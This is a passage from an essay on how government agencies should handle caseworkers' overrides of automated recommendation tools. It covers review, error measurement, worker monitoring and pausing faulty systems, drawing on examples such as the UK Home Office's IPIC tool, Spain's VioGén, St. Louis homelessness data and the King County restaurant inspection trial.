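Even when workers are free to override a system, having to spend a few minutes writing an explanation can be enough to discourage them. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend the next step in immigration cases, including deportations. In a document from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office says that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and that it sets no targets for either. But the campaign group Privacy International studied training materials for the tool and found that officials only have to explain their decision when they reject a recommendation. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools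 in immigration operations* calls such features "design nudges".

LOTI suggests a screen that takes less effort. It would show the social worker that the case mentions a new mental health diagnosis and recent financial stress, and let her answer yes or no to whether this matches her assessment. LOTI also argues that qualified staff, who need not be managers, should always make the final decision in high-stakes cases.

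The social worker in the story is right, which makes the free override look better than it generally is. The same rule would let a colleague lower a correct alert because the parents seemed pleasant. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) offers a test for telling such cases apart. In its theoretical model, an organisation can act on an algorithm's prediction itself or leave the decision to a worker who knows more but may want something different. It should leave the decision to the worker only if it would have made the same choice after seeing what the worker saw. A benefits agency that had read the employer's letter would have kept the woman's rent benefit running, so the officer needs no second signature for that kind of correction. But the agency might not agree with an officer who overrides a proposal out of sympathy.

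The test is easier to apply to a type of override than to a single case, because the agency hasn't seen what the worker saw. It is therefore worth estimating the effects of requiring a second signature for each type. Suppose a council's software raises 100 urgent alerts a month, and social workers want to lower 30 of them, rightly in 27 cases and wrongly in 3. If they can lower alerts freely, 27 families avoid a needless urgent call, and three children who need help wait longer for it. If a manager must sign and spots two of the three mistakes, two of those children get help in time. But if the investigation team always calls before the manager is free, all 27 families get the needless call. Requiring the signature is then worthwhile only if leaving a child in danger is more than 13.5 times as bad as a needless call. Many people would accept that ratio in child protection, but far fewer would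 accept a similar one for errors over parking permits.

Most of the harm in this calculation also comes from what happens during the wait. In LOTI's story, the alert takes effect immediately, while the correction has to wait. The council could instead hold the call for two hours whenever a social worker disputes an alert, and let any senior colleague on duty sign off. Three children in real danger would wait up to two hours longer, but most of the 27 needless calls would never happen. In a benefits office the choice is simpler, because the agency can keep paying until someone signs off.

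Requiring a second signature can also leave nobody able to judge the case, because the social worker who has read the notes cannot change the result, and the manager who can change it may approve it without reading them. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. LOTI warns in *Humans in the Loop* that a council may have real human oversight that still falls short of this standard. It also points out that officers cannot be held to any expectations if their role has no defined parameters. A published limit therefore helps workers too, because it tells them which decisions they will have to answer for.

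### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

An agency can make overrides easier in one direction than in the other. In the rent benefit office, an officer might need only a written reason to keep a benefit running when the software proposes ending it, but a colleague's signature to end a benefit that the software would continue. The agency would make some overpayments, but no officer could end a tenant's benefit on their own judgement alone.

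Child protection and policing often have the opposite rule, because agencies there are more afraid of doing too little than too much. Under one American child protection procedure, a social worker may raise a family's risk score by one level, with a written reason and a supervisor's approval, but may not lower it. At a later reassessment, after at least six months with the family, she may also lower it by one level, because by then she knows the family well. In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will be violent again. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. They may have agreed with the score in those cases, or found it easier not to change it.

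The American procedure limits both when a worker may depart from the score and how far she may go. *Delegation without Priors* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats these limits as separate choices. Tighter limits make misuse harder, but they also make decisions less responsive to circumstances. The paper looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss when an organisation cannot tell which circumstances will be common. That rule sets the limits partly at random, which a public agency could hardly defend to a claimant who drew the stricter version. Separating the two limits is still useful, because an agency that worries about large mistakes can make it easy to depart from the default but restrict how far workers may go. The rent benefit table does this by sending larger corrections to a second officer.

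Rules that depend on an override's direction have two weaknesses. First, the agency has to say whom the override helps. Lowering LOTI's alert helps the parents if the social worker is right, and harms the child if she is wrong. Raising a VioGén score protects the woman and can lead to closer police attention to the man. Second, if workers can only raise risk scores, the average score rises, but the number of investigators stays the same. In a county like Allegheny, which investigated about the same share of reports with or without its tool, each family that a worker moves up the list pushes another one down.

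### Capping the number of overrides

A cap limits how many times workers can override the system, even when further overrides are justified. If the social worker may lower only five alerts a month, the sixth wrongly flagged family gets the distressing call because the cap has been reached. A benefits agency would find such a rule hard to defend legally, because an officer who corrects a back pay error is applying the law, and the claimant's right to the money can't depend on how many errors the officer has already corrected that month.

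A cap makes more sense when each override uses up something scarce, such as a room in supported housing. Workers in such services often have an unwritten cap, because free places, managers' patience and working hours all run out. Pokharel and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a worker should use a limited number of overrides.

In their model of a homelessness service, two households arrive in each period and the service has one place to give. The default gives it to the household in greater need, but the caseworker can override this and give it to the other household. The gain from overriding is how much more the other household would benefit, or zero if it would not benefit more. The caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods and wants to maximize the total gain.

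Let V(τ, k) be the total welfare she can expect when τ periods remain, counting the present one, and she has k overrides left and uses them as well as possible. If she overrides now, she enters the next period with k − 1 overrides, and if she doesn't, she still has k. An override therefore costs her

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is what one more override would be worth from the next period on. She should override only if the gain in front of her is at least that large.

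The smallest interesting case has two periods and one override. In each period, an override has a one-half chance of helping, because the two households are equally likely to be the one that would benefit more. When an override would help, the gain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so many gains are small and a few are large.

- In the second period there is nothing left to save for, so she uses a remaining override whenever it helps. It is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average.
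- In the first period she should therefore override only if the gain is at least 0.5. An override helps half the time, and the gain then exceeds 0.5 with probability e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The chance that she overrides is 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.30.
- When she does override in the first period, the average gain is 1.5. When she doesn't, she keeps an override worth 0.5. Her expected total is 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.70 × 0.5, or about 0.80.

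If she used the override at the first chance instead, she would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 1.00 if there were no cap. Saving the override carefully recovers only about a fifth of the 0.25 lost to the cap.

The threshold for using an override depends on how much time and how many overrides are left. With three periods left, a worker should hold out for a gain of at least 0.80 if she has one override, but 0.20 is enough if she has two. A worker who uses an override on Friday for a small gain that she would have refused on Monday may be following the best rule consistently, although the two households involved would find that hard to accept.

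### When to save an override

Pokharel and colleagues' main result is that the size of the gains does not affect how often the caseworker should override. If every gain in the example were a hundred times larger, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 50, but she would still override in the first period about 30 per cent of the time. The researchers call this a behavioural invariance. It holds for any number of periods and overrides, provided that gains are independent across periods and their distributions differ only by shifting or stretching.

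The shape of the distribution of gains from overrides does matter. If most gains are modest and a few are enormous, as when a housing place averts an immediate danger, the caseworker should save her overrides for those few cases. If the gains are all similar, she should use them earlier, because waiting is unlikely to turn up anything much better. Pokharel and colleagues simulated the two-period case with distributions that had the same average benefit but different spreads. The caseworker overrode in the first period about 32 per cent of the time when the spread was narrow and about 20 per cent when it was wide.

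"Earlier" is relative, though. In a simulation with 20 periods and five overrides, the rate of overriding was almost constant when gains were similar, but most overrides came at the end when large gains were rare. A manager who notices in the middle of the month that a worker has hardly used her overrides can't conclude that she defers too much to the software. She may be right to save them for rare cases with large gains.

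### Overrides in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no official scoring rule to override, so the researchers reconstructed their usual practice with a short decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about 34 features of each household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction, as about 21 per cent did. Some of these may be errors in the tree rather than overrides, since nobody recorded the caseworkers' usual routine, but the main patterns barely changed when the researchers made the tree simpler or more complex.

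Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards services where places had opened. In weeks after about four more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker moved a household down from transitional housing to shelter were 19 per cent lower. The odds of a move up were about 10 per cent higher, though this figure is less certain. When shelter beds opened, the pattern reversed. The overall rate of overrides hardly changed.

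Overrides were also more common on Mondays, when the odds were 24 per cent higher than on the other weekdays. If the rate on those days were 20 per cent, the Monday rate would be about 24 per cent. The odds were 30 per cent lower in November and 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. This looks like the early use of overrides that the model predicts when gains are similar. But the rate did not keep falling, and by February it was statistically indistinguishable from October's.

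Pokharel and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the rationing of overrides from other explanations with their data. Fewer staff work at weekends, so difficult decisions may wait until Monday, and a household that has waited two days may arrive in a worse state than a typical weekday case. October brings new budgets and reporting cycles. Pokharel and colleagues also tested whether the number of free places mattered more as the fiscal year went on, which would have been a sign of rationing, and found no evidence of it. Anyone who thinks that scarcity affects judgement would also expect the link with free places, with or without their model.

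In St. Louis, households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had larger estimated gains than randomly chosen groups, but were less vulnerable. An override that helped one household may have kept a needier one out, so a rule letting workers override the system to help people would not have settled which household should come first.

### When the worker misjudges the gain

The model's main weakness is its assumption that the caseworker knows the exact gain from each override. Real workers misjudge it, as most judges in the bail study did when they overrode the algorithm. Pokharel and colleagues expect that a worker who can't see the gain exactly should still apply a threshold, using her best estimate. They think the invariance would hold if her errors grew in proportion to the gains, but don't know whether it would if the errors had a fixed size.

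The assumption also means the model can't be used to decide whether an agency should have a cap. If gains are never negative, no override can do harm, so having no cap always comes out best. Suppose instead that a worker is right in two out of three overrides, and that the citizen gains 1 from each correct override and loses 1 from each wrong one. The average override then gains the citizen a third, so a cap only prevents useful work. If the citizen loses 3 from each wrong override, the average override loses a third, and the agency should withdraw the power to override that type of decision, since a cap would only limit the damage.

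Capping a fallible worker's overrides could still help if it made her save them for the cases she was surest about, and if she was right more often in those cases. But an agency could get the same effect by asking for a second signature only when she is unsure, and then no family would lose a correction because its case came up after she had reached the monthly cap.

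## Reviewing and measuring workers' decisions

A second signature or a cap prevents some bad overrides, but most decisions in a large office take effect with one person's approval, and that officer's mistakes may go unnoticed, even by the officer. In the rent benefit office, a colleague from another team therefore reads every override and every decision to end a benefit no more than two weeks after it is made.

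### From a written reason to feedback

The review starts with what the officer wrote when he made the decision. A colleague can't check a note that reads only "software wrong". A useful note names the fact, the evidence and the change. On the woman's file, the officer would write that the May figure includes back pay, that the employer's letter confirms it, and that the benefit continues. That takes a minute or two. A menu of causes, such as "one-off payment" or "wrong person", helps the agency count overrides but can't replace the written note, because hurried officers pick the first entry and a fault that nobody foresaw will appear only under "other".

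The reviewer can also use the officer's reason to decide what to check. If he corrected a figure, she checks whether the letter supports him. If he departed from the rule because he thought applying it would defeat its purpose, she has to ask whether the law allowed him to do so and whether he would do the same for the next claimant. He should write the reason at the time, because if he writes it after a complaint, he is more likely to defend the decision than to record why he made it.

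Colleagues can't read every file. If they read only the overrides, they never see the wrong proposals that officers accepted, and an officer can escape review by accepting. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman 2017), a review of research on how agencies improve their decisions, cites a parallel from American immigration courts, where the easiest way for a judge to keep a decision out of review is to grant the applicant some form of relief. An agency avoids this by randomly sampling accepted proposals as well as overrides, so that officers can't predict which files colleagues will read. If there are few overrides, colleagues can read them all.

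The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises other agencies on procedure, says in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) that such reviews should find both mistakes in single cases and problems across a whole programme, such as a legal standard that staff misapply. ACUS also suggests combining several methods, including peer review, random samples and reviews of selected kinds of case. According to its *Draft Recommendations for Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), random sampling can leave reviewers reading many files with nothing wrong in them. Stratified sampling, which takes extra files of a chosen kind, directs attention to known errors but may systematically miss others.

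The reviewer should decide the case from the documents before she sees the officer's decision, so that his answer does not sway hers. They then compare answers. Sometimes one of them has missed a document, or both have read the same letter and disagree about what the scheme means by "regular" earnings. In the latter case, the guidance is unclear and the question belongs with the legal policy unit. ACUS mentions peer reviews before a decision goes out. These suit decisions to end a benefit, because the agency can keep paying for a few days while a colleague reads the file. Holding up an approval would only delay money that a claimant needs.

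Finally, the officer has to see the result of the review. Ho and Sherman cite an official inquiry that found most of the judges who decide disability claims at the US Social Security Administration never received the results of quality reviews of their decisions. They also cite an analysis of health care trials in which more frequent feedback worked better. The officer should learn within days whether his colleague agreed, and later what happened to the claimant and to any software fault the officer reported.

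### The King County trial

The best evidence that peer review changes frontline decisions comes from restaurant inspections. In 2014, the public health department for Seattle and King County was planning a new hygiene rating system for restaurants, and its inspectors doubted that their findings were consistent enough. Becky Elias, who managed the food programme, told Stanford Lawyer that restaurant owners often said the last inspector had done things differently, which made inspectors doubt one another. She and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, designed a randomised trial of peer review with the department's food safety staff. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes the results.

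The researchers randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review, while the other half carried on as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the first half spent one full day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. According to Elias (2017), in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, the pairs inspected full-service restaurants outside both inspectors' usual areas, took turns leading, and scored each restaurant separately before discussing their differences.

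The group also met every week, and the organisers used the disagreements to decide what to discuss. In one exercise, the inspectors went through the five conditions a kitchen must meet to keep food out of temperature control for up to four hours, and worked out whether they had any discretion over each. They had none over food still on display after four hours, but some over how a kitchen marks the time and how detailed its written procedure must be.

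They then applied the rule to invented cases. In one, a hot case holds chicken at 120°F (49°C), and the kitchen has no written procedure, discard time or clear record of the starting temperature, so the inspector must cite a violation. In another, a cook labels cooked meat with a four-hour limit and says she throws away what is left, but she can't find the written procedure. If inspectors have not found this kitchen using the rule before, they may pass it, provided they note that it needs the procedure by the next inspection and check then. Passing the second kitchen resembles a reasoned override, because the inspector departs from a requirement, records why and follows up.

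When two inspectors examined the same kitchen together, they cited major items differently in 60 per cent of inspections, according to Ho and Elias (2019) in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*. In Seattle, for example, two inspectors watched a restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation.

The researchers then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both halves had done independently. Peer review caused inspectors to detect and score 17 to 19 per cent more violations. Inspectors' findings also appeared to become more consistent with one another because, as Ho explained in an article with Elias, most of the increase came from people who had previously been reluctant to cite anything. The effect occurred in ordinary inspections, without a colleague in the room.

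Inspectors picked up techniques from each other during peer review, although the department had feared it would cause tension among the staff and one inspector remembered an earlier attempt at standardisation as "torture". Three of them mentioned a colleague with 18 years' experience who asked delicatessen managers whether they could take their meat slicers apart. If a manager didn't know how, the inspector could show them. The year before, a slicer that looked spotless but hadn't been cleaned inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak.

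Elias estimated that peer review raised the time each inspector spent on training and quality work from 145 to 189 hours a year, or from 7 to 9 per cent of the working year. Standardisation and quality checks doubled from 48 to 96 hours, while shorter staff meetings saved four. The department considered this worthwhile and extended peer review to all its food inspectors, to be done every month or every other month. It also wrote standards for common violations that inspectors had scored inconsistently.

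A higher count of violations does not show how many of the extra citations were correct or made anyone safer. The trial also tested the joint visits, weekly meetings and new guidance together, so it can't show which of them had the most effect. Ho and Elias report that large differences between inspectors remained.

The trial cannot show whether peer review helps people who work with automated advice, because the inspectors had no recommendation to accept or reject and looked at the kitchen itself. If two benefit officers look at a file that contains only the payroll figure of 2,100 euros, both will agree to end the woman's benefit. Peer review could then make officers more consistent without making them more accurate, so the reviewer needs the same access to outside evidence as the officer. Goldsmith and Yang describe a practice closer to this situation in Danish job placement services,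 where caseworkers discuss borderline cases together to agree on how to interpret a score that predicts long-term unemployment. Their example does not show whether the practice improves decisions.

Peer review has had mixed results elsewhere. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to discuss sentences. Ho and Elias recount that one Detroit judge reported the meetings affected the sentence in a third of cases. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* describes a later experiment in which 336 scientific experts agreed, over three years, to comment on American patent applications. Ho and Ouellette, who ran the experiment, found much weaker results and much higher costs than earlier writers had expected. The design may explain part of the difference, because these reviewers were outsiders advising patent examiners, whereas King County's inspectors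 reviewed each other.

### Peer review, audits and appeals

Many agencies leave quality control to audits and citizens' appeals, which come after the work is done. Ho and Sherman compared audits and appeals with training before the job starts and with four methods used while staff work: peer review, monitoring, publishing performance figures and performance pay. They conclude that the methods used during the work seem more successful than audits and appeals.

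Appeals are a poor check on consistency because the people affected choose which decisions to contest. In the American disability system, claimants were more likely to appeal against harsher judges, but the appeal body was no more likely to reverse the judges whose decisions were furthest from the norm than other judges. New York's restaurant scores were about as inconsistent after appeal hearings as before them. Claimants still need the right to appeal, but agencies should not rely on appeals to measure how often their officers are wrong.

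The case against audits is weaker. Ho and Sherman found only qualitative case studies from the United States, and the rigorous trials come from developing countries. In Indonesia, more government audits reduced the money missing from village road projects. In the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors under-reported pollution when the firms they checked paid them, and reported more honestly when a central fund paid them. Independent audits can evidently work, at least where the problem is theft or pollution rather than a difficult judgement about a claimant.

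The evidence for peer review in government is also limited. Ho and Sherman found only one randomised trial in an agency, Ho's own in King County. Studies of doctors and trainee teachers mostly found similar results. The most rigorous research on quality control more broadly comes from health care, education and job training, so a benefits agency has to generalise from quite different work.

More trials have tested monitoring, and many of its effects faded. Electronic monitoring of staff in Pakistani and Indian health services improved results at first, but the gains shrank over time. In an Indian scheme to make nurses attend work, local administrators let nurses claim more and more exempt days, which weakened the scheme. Peer review can fade in the same way if busy teams begin to approve each other's files without reading them. ACUS recommends that agencies regularly assess whether their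 reviews achieve their purpose. In the rent benefit office, a manager could check how long files wait for a reviewer and how often the reviewer and the officer disagree, because reviewers who never disagree may not be reading the files.

### What the override rate leaves out

The override rate, the share of automated recommendations that workers change, is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose two teams each handle 10,000 cases, the software makes the wrong recommendation in 800 of each team's cases, and each team overrides 300 recommendations. Both teams have an override rate of 3 per cent. An override is right if it corrects a software error and wrong if it changes a correct recommendation.

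| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 800 | 800 |
| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Right overrides | 180 | 285 |
| Wrong overrides | 120 | 15 |
| Software errors that the team accepted | 620 | 515 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 740 | 530 |

The final number of errors is the software's errors, minus the right overrides, plus the wrong ones. For Team A that is 800 − 180 + 120 = 740, and for Team B it is 800 − 285 + 15 = 530. Team A's overrides reduced errors by 60 and Team B's by 270, but a manager who saw only the override rate would think the teams were identical. If fewer than 150 of Team A's 300 overrides had been right, its claimants would have been better off with no overrides.

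The rate can also mislead over time, because it falls both when the software improves and when officers become too busy to check.

In a real office, nobody knows in advance that the software made 800 errors. Reviewers can read all 300 of Team A's overrides and find the 120 wrong ones, but the software errors that the team accepted are scattered among the other 9,700 files. Reading all of those would take years, so the agency draws a random sample of 400 from them. Suppose the reviewers find 26 wrong decisions in the sample, which is 6.5 per cent.

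For a share p in a sample of n files, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.065 and n = 400, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 4.1 and 8.9 per cent. Across the 9,700 accepted cases, a share of 6.5 per cent means about 630 missed errors, with a plausible range of 400 to 860. Adding the 120 wrong overrides gives a best estimate of 750 errors for Team A, close to the true 740.

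Reading 400 accepted files and 300 overrides at half an hour each takes 350 hours, or less than three months of one officer's time. That sample is enough to show that Team A misses many errors, but not to show which team misses more. The error rate in accepted cases is 6.4 per cent for Team A and 5.3 per cent for Team B, and an agency would need about 3,600 files from each team to distinguish a gap that small from chance. Reviewing overrides distinguishes the teams with far fewer files, because one team made 120 wrong overrides and the other made 15.

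The agency might review extra files from a risky group, such as claimants whose earnings suddenly rose. It should then estimate errors separately for each group, because risky files make up a larger share of the sample than of all accepted cases. Suppose 700 of Team A's accepted cases are risky and 9,000 are not, and reviewers read 200 of each. They find 40 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. The estimate is 20 per cent of 700, or 140, plus 5 per cent of 9,000, or 450, which makes 590 missed errors. Combining the two samples would give 50 errors in 400 files, or 12.5 per cent, and overestimate the total at about 1,200.

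All these figures are accurate only if the reviewers are right, and King County's inspectors disagreed with each other in most kitchens. If the reviewers wrongly faulted one in twenty of Team A's correct decisions, the sample would show an error rate of about 11 per cent instead of 6.4. Two people should therefore review some of the files independently. If they often disagree, the agency should clarify its guidance before comparing teams.

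### Test cases, appeals and groups of citizens

An agency can also place files with a known error among the ordinary ones and count how many of them officers catch. If 50 such files resembled the software's real mistakes, Team A would catch about 11 and Team B about 18, though 50 files are too few to judge individual officers. Nobody has to argue afterwards about the right answer. Ho and Sherman cite a trial in India in which decoy observers improved police behaviour even when supervisors would never learn the results. Staff should know that the agency uses test files, but not which ones they are, and the payment system must ignore the test files.

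Successful appeals are also evidence. Somebody outside the team has examined each of these decisions closely, often with documents that the officer never saw. The appeals can reveal a type of error, such as mistakes in back pay, that a small random sample might miss. But people rarely appeal against an overpayment, and a team may have few successful appeals because its claimants don't know how to object.

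Total errors can also hide differences between groups of citizens. In Virginia, for example, judges departed from a risk score more often in favour of young defendants and against Black ones. A benefits agency should compare groups by errors in the final decisions rather than override rates, because a higher override rate for one group may only mean that the software works badly for that group. It should count wrongly ended and wrongly continued benefits separately. The sample also has to be large enough for each group. If only 60 of the 400 accepted files concern claimants who needed an interpreter, and six contain errors, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent, with a margin of error of almost 8 points. Reading 300 files from that group would reduce the margin to about 3.4 points.

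### Comparing workers with one another

Goldsmith, a former deputy mayor of New York, wants supervisors to use such data on individual workers. In an essay for Vital City, a New York publication, he writes that if AI finds an inspector issuing warnings at twice the rate of her peers in similar neighbourhoods, a supervisor should talk to her and coach her. If it finds that fines in one borough follow the owner's race more closely than the severity of the violation, the agency has found a problem that would have gone unnoticed for years in the old paper files.

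The second example is stronger because it concerns harm to citizens that no single file would reveal. A difference between two workers is harder to interpret. Suppose 40 inspectors each make 50 visits a month, and each has the same 10 per cent chance of issuing a warning on any visit. The typical inspector will issue five warnings a month, but on average about one of the 40 will issue ten or more by luck. A system that flags anyone who issues at least twice the typical number would wrongly flag at least one inspector in nearly two months out of three. Over a year of 600 visits, luck would practically never double anyone's rate, so supervisors should compare workers over long periods.

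The cases also have to be comparable. Some New York restaurant inspectors gave an average of 15 violation points and others 50, at a time when 28 counted as a failed inspection. Ho points out that the restaurants could not explain a gap that large, because the health department assigned inspectors to them at random. King County mostly assigned inspectors by postcode, so a strict inspector's figures could look the same as those of an inspector in a dirty neighbourhood. An unfavourable timetable can also make an inspector look lenient. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports an estimate that American inspectors would cite about 241,000 more violations a year if agencies removed the scheduling effects that weaken scrutiny and doubled another effect that strengthens it.

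Even a real difference in override rates does not show who is at fault. A benefit officer who overrides twice as many proposals as her colleagues may be the only one who reads employers' letters. A good supervisor would learn this in the coaching conversation Goldsmith recommends and then coach the others. But an anxious officer may avoid that conversation by overriding about as often as everyone else.

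Research supports that concern. Ho and Sherman cite an experiment at a private company in which workers under direct observation kept to the official method and stopped using better techniques that their supervisors didn't know about. They also judge that telling staff how they rank against their peers "does not appear to work well", though the results vary. Trainee health workers in one trial got lower exam scores when they received rankings, and in another trial salespeople sold more after the company stopped ranking them.

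Goldsmith and Yang report a similar problem in Brazil's environmental police, where commanders used dashboards to watch patrols in real time and check whether officers followed protocol. Officers said they began to favour what the dashboard measured, such as how often they patrolled, over their own judgement of where they were needed. Goldsmith and Yang conclude that visibility can strengthen accountability while narrowing professional judgement, and that staff trust the technology less if they see it as a tool of control. They also cite research on legal professionals who obscured data and dragged their feet to escape algorithmic oversight.

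After King County introduced public restaurant ratings, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but an independent team found no appreciable change in how kitchens handled food. Ho and Elias interpret this as a sign that the ratings made inspectors less strict. Peer review had earlier made reluctant inspectors more willing to cite violations, and the ratings seem to have had the opposite effect.

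In Vital City, Goldsmith warns that agencies may monitor their staff too closely and that managers may rubber-stamp whatever the algorithm suggests. He calls for clear limits on monitoring, strong human oversight, serious investment in training and a simple way for residents to question a decision. In his interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, he adds that employees also need a clear procedure for challenging decisions. He does not say which data supervisors may collect or how they may use them, so each agency has to decide that itself.

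The rent benefit agency could let the software compare officers' decisions on similar files but not their keystrokes, breaks or telephone calls. If the software flagged an officer, a colleague would read some of his files. The officer would see the same figures as his supervisor and could explain them first. The agency could also keep the results out of decisions on pay and promotion. American law already goes further for administrative law judges, who decide individual claims inside agencies. ACUS notes that agencies may review these judges' decisions but may not rate their job performance or give them awards. The rent benefit agency would still need some way to deal with an officer who repeatedly ignores his colleagues' corrections. It could use the ordinary disciplinary procedure, which relies on files that people have read rather than on a ranking.

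An agency can also measure whether monitoring has made its staff defensive. Suppose Team B's officers learn that supervisors now compare override rates, and they override only when they are very sure they can defend the decision. Their overrides fall from 300 to 200, of which 190 are right. Because 95 per cent of the overrides are still right, a supervisor's dashboard would show no loss of quality. But final errors rise from 530 to 620, and the agency would find the increase only by checking the sample of accepted cases.

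## Changing or stopping a system when workers object

When the officer keeps the woman's rent benefit running, he helps one claimant. The program still counts back pay as regular earnings, so next month it will propose ending somebody else's benefit, and another officer will have to notice. An agency can go on correcting such cases one at a time for years. Under agile accountability, as under Sabel and Simon's rolling rules, the officer's objection must also reach someone who can change the program, and that person must answer it.

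### From an override to a new rule

The agency first has to collect objections to the system in one place. Most will be overrides with a written reason, but an officer who accepts a proposal despite his doubts leaves no override, and complaints and successful appeals usually go to other departments. A small agency can manage with one shared list, provided that any employee can add a suspected fault without having overridden anything. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which investigated the Australian debt scheme, recommends a system for bringing tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues to the attention of senior officers.

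Next, an analyst looks for patterns in the overrides. Suppose that over three months reviewers uphold 60 overrides of proposals to end a benefit, and that 34 of the written reasons mention a one-off payment, such as back pay or a bonus. Other officers will have accepted the same kind of proposal, so the analyst searches for every claimant whose payroll total exceeded 1,600 euros for a single month and then fell back. She finds 90. Officers corrected 34 of these cases, so up to 56 people may have lost a benefit they were entitled to. The agency should check their files before anyone decides how to repair the program.

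The list should then name an owner for the fault and a deadline for responding. For the rent benefit, the owner is the legal policy unit, which is already responsible for the definition of "earnings". Within a set period, such as 30 days, the unit must accept the objection, reject it with a reason, or state what evidence it still needs. Rejection can be right, for example when officers object that the 1,600-euro limit is too low. The unit can then only tell them that parliament sets the limit and pass their point to the ministry.

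The unit could repair the back pay error by changing a threshold, so that the program proposes ending a benefit only after earnings have been above the limit for two months. This is quick, but people whose regular earnings have risen get an extra month's benefit. Or the unit could change the rule, so that the program sends the claimant a letter about a sudden rise before proposing anything, which works only if people reply. It could also change the data source and ask employers for payroll records that separate regular wages from one-off payments. That removes the cause of the error, but may take a year to arrange. The agency might use the two-month threshold now and drop it when better records arrive.

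Before the change takes effect, the agency runs both versions on the same closed files. Suppose it uses 1,000 files in which officers have established the facts. Regular earnings rose above the limit in 90 of them, a one-off payment pushed the total over it in 60, and nothing changed in the other 850.

| | Old version | Two-month version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals to end a benefit | 150 | 88 |
| Correct proposals | 90 | 84 |
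| Wrong proposals | 60 | 4 |
| Benefits that should have ended but continue | 0 | 6 |

Errors fall from 60 to 10, and more than half of those 10 favour the claimant. The 84 correct endings also come a month later, which costs about 25,000 euros if the benefit averages 300 euros a month. An agency that tested the new version only on back pay files would have missed both this cost and the six new errors.

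Closed files can't show how officers and claimants will react, so a short pilot in one office should follow. Mergel (2026), in *Agile and Adaptive Leadership in the Public Sector*, suggests asking whether a pilot runs under typical rather than ideal conditions, and whether it led to explicit changes. A pilot in the best-staffed office, with a launch date already fixed, fails both tests.

Finally, the agency tells its workers what it did. The Royal Commission recommended that managers have constructive processes to review and respond to staff feedback. For the rent benefit, a few lines would be enough to explain that the program now waits for a second month, that 34 overrides led to the change, and that officers should still look out for one-off payments spread over two months. Officers whose objections failed need an answer too, or they will stop objecting.

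### Who can pause a system

Even a quick repair takes weeks, and the faulty program keeps making proposals in the meantime. Somebody needs the authority to stop it, but the people who see the fault first are usually junior. An agency can give junior staff the authority to make limited pauses and require more seniority for broader ones. For example, any officer could hold the case they are working on, a team leader could stop one type of proposal throughout the agency for ten working days, and the head of claims could switch off the whole system. A union agreement can also give staff representatives the right to request a pause.

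The agency has to decide beforehand what happens to citizens during a pause. For the rent benefit, payments would continue at the last correct amount while officers handled changes by hand. Suppose the software proposes ending 200 benefits a month, 180 of them rightly. At 300 euros each, a month's pause would cost 54,000 euros in payments that should have stopped. Staff who dislike the software could misuse the power to pause it, but a short time limit, a written reason and a colleague's review limit the harm. Pausing new applications would be more serious, because people with no income would have to wait.

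Some pauses should be automatic, so that they do not depend on anyone having the courage to object. If reviewers normally uphold overrides of 5 per cent of the 200 monthly proposals, or about 10, the agency could pause the system in any month when the number reaches 20. Chance alone would cause a pause about once in 30 years. A fault that raised the true rate to 12 per cent would trigger a pause in its first month about 84 per cent of the time, but one that raised it to 8 per cent would do so in fewer than one month in five. The agency therefore also needs other triggers, such as five upheld overrides with the same cause, an eviction after a wrongly stopped payment, or legal advice that a rule has no basis in law.

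The program should also stop making a type of proposal if the legal policy unit has not answered an objection to it after 30 days, and should not start again until the unit answers. Otherwise, delay favours whoever wants the system to keep running.

Restarting a system should be harder than pausing it. Whoever approves a restart should not be answerable for the savings the system is supposed to bring, and should receive a written account of the fault, the changes made and how the new version performed in testing. The EU's AI Act will require an agency to suspend a high-risk system, and inform its provider, if the agency has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

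An agency can't reliably stop a system when workers object if the supplier controls whether it can be turned off. The contract should let the agency turn off one type of proposal without the supplier's consent or a fee, and should set a deadline and a price for urgent changes. The agency also needs the rules in readable form, the logs, a copy of the system for testing and notice before the supplier changes anything. Payment terms can also discourage a pause. A supplier paid for each processed case has a reason to resist one, and a guaranteed minimum volume makes the agency pay for cases it no longer sends. Agencies should settle these terms before they sign, because the supplier can charge for each of them afterwards.

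### Robodebt

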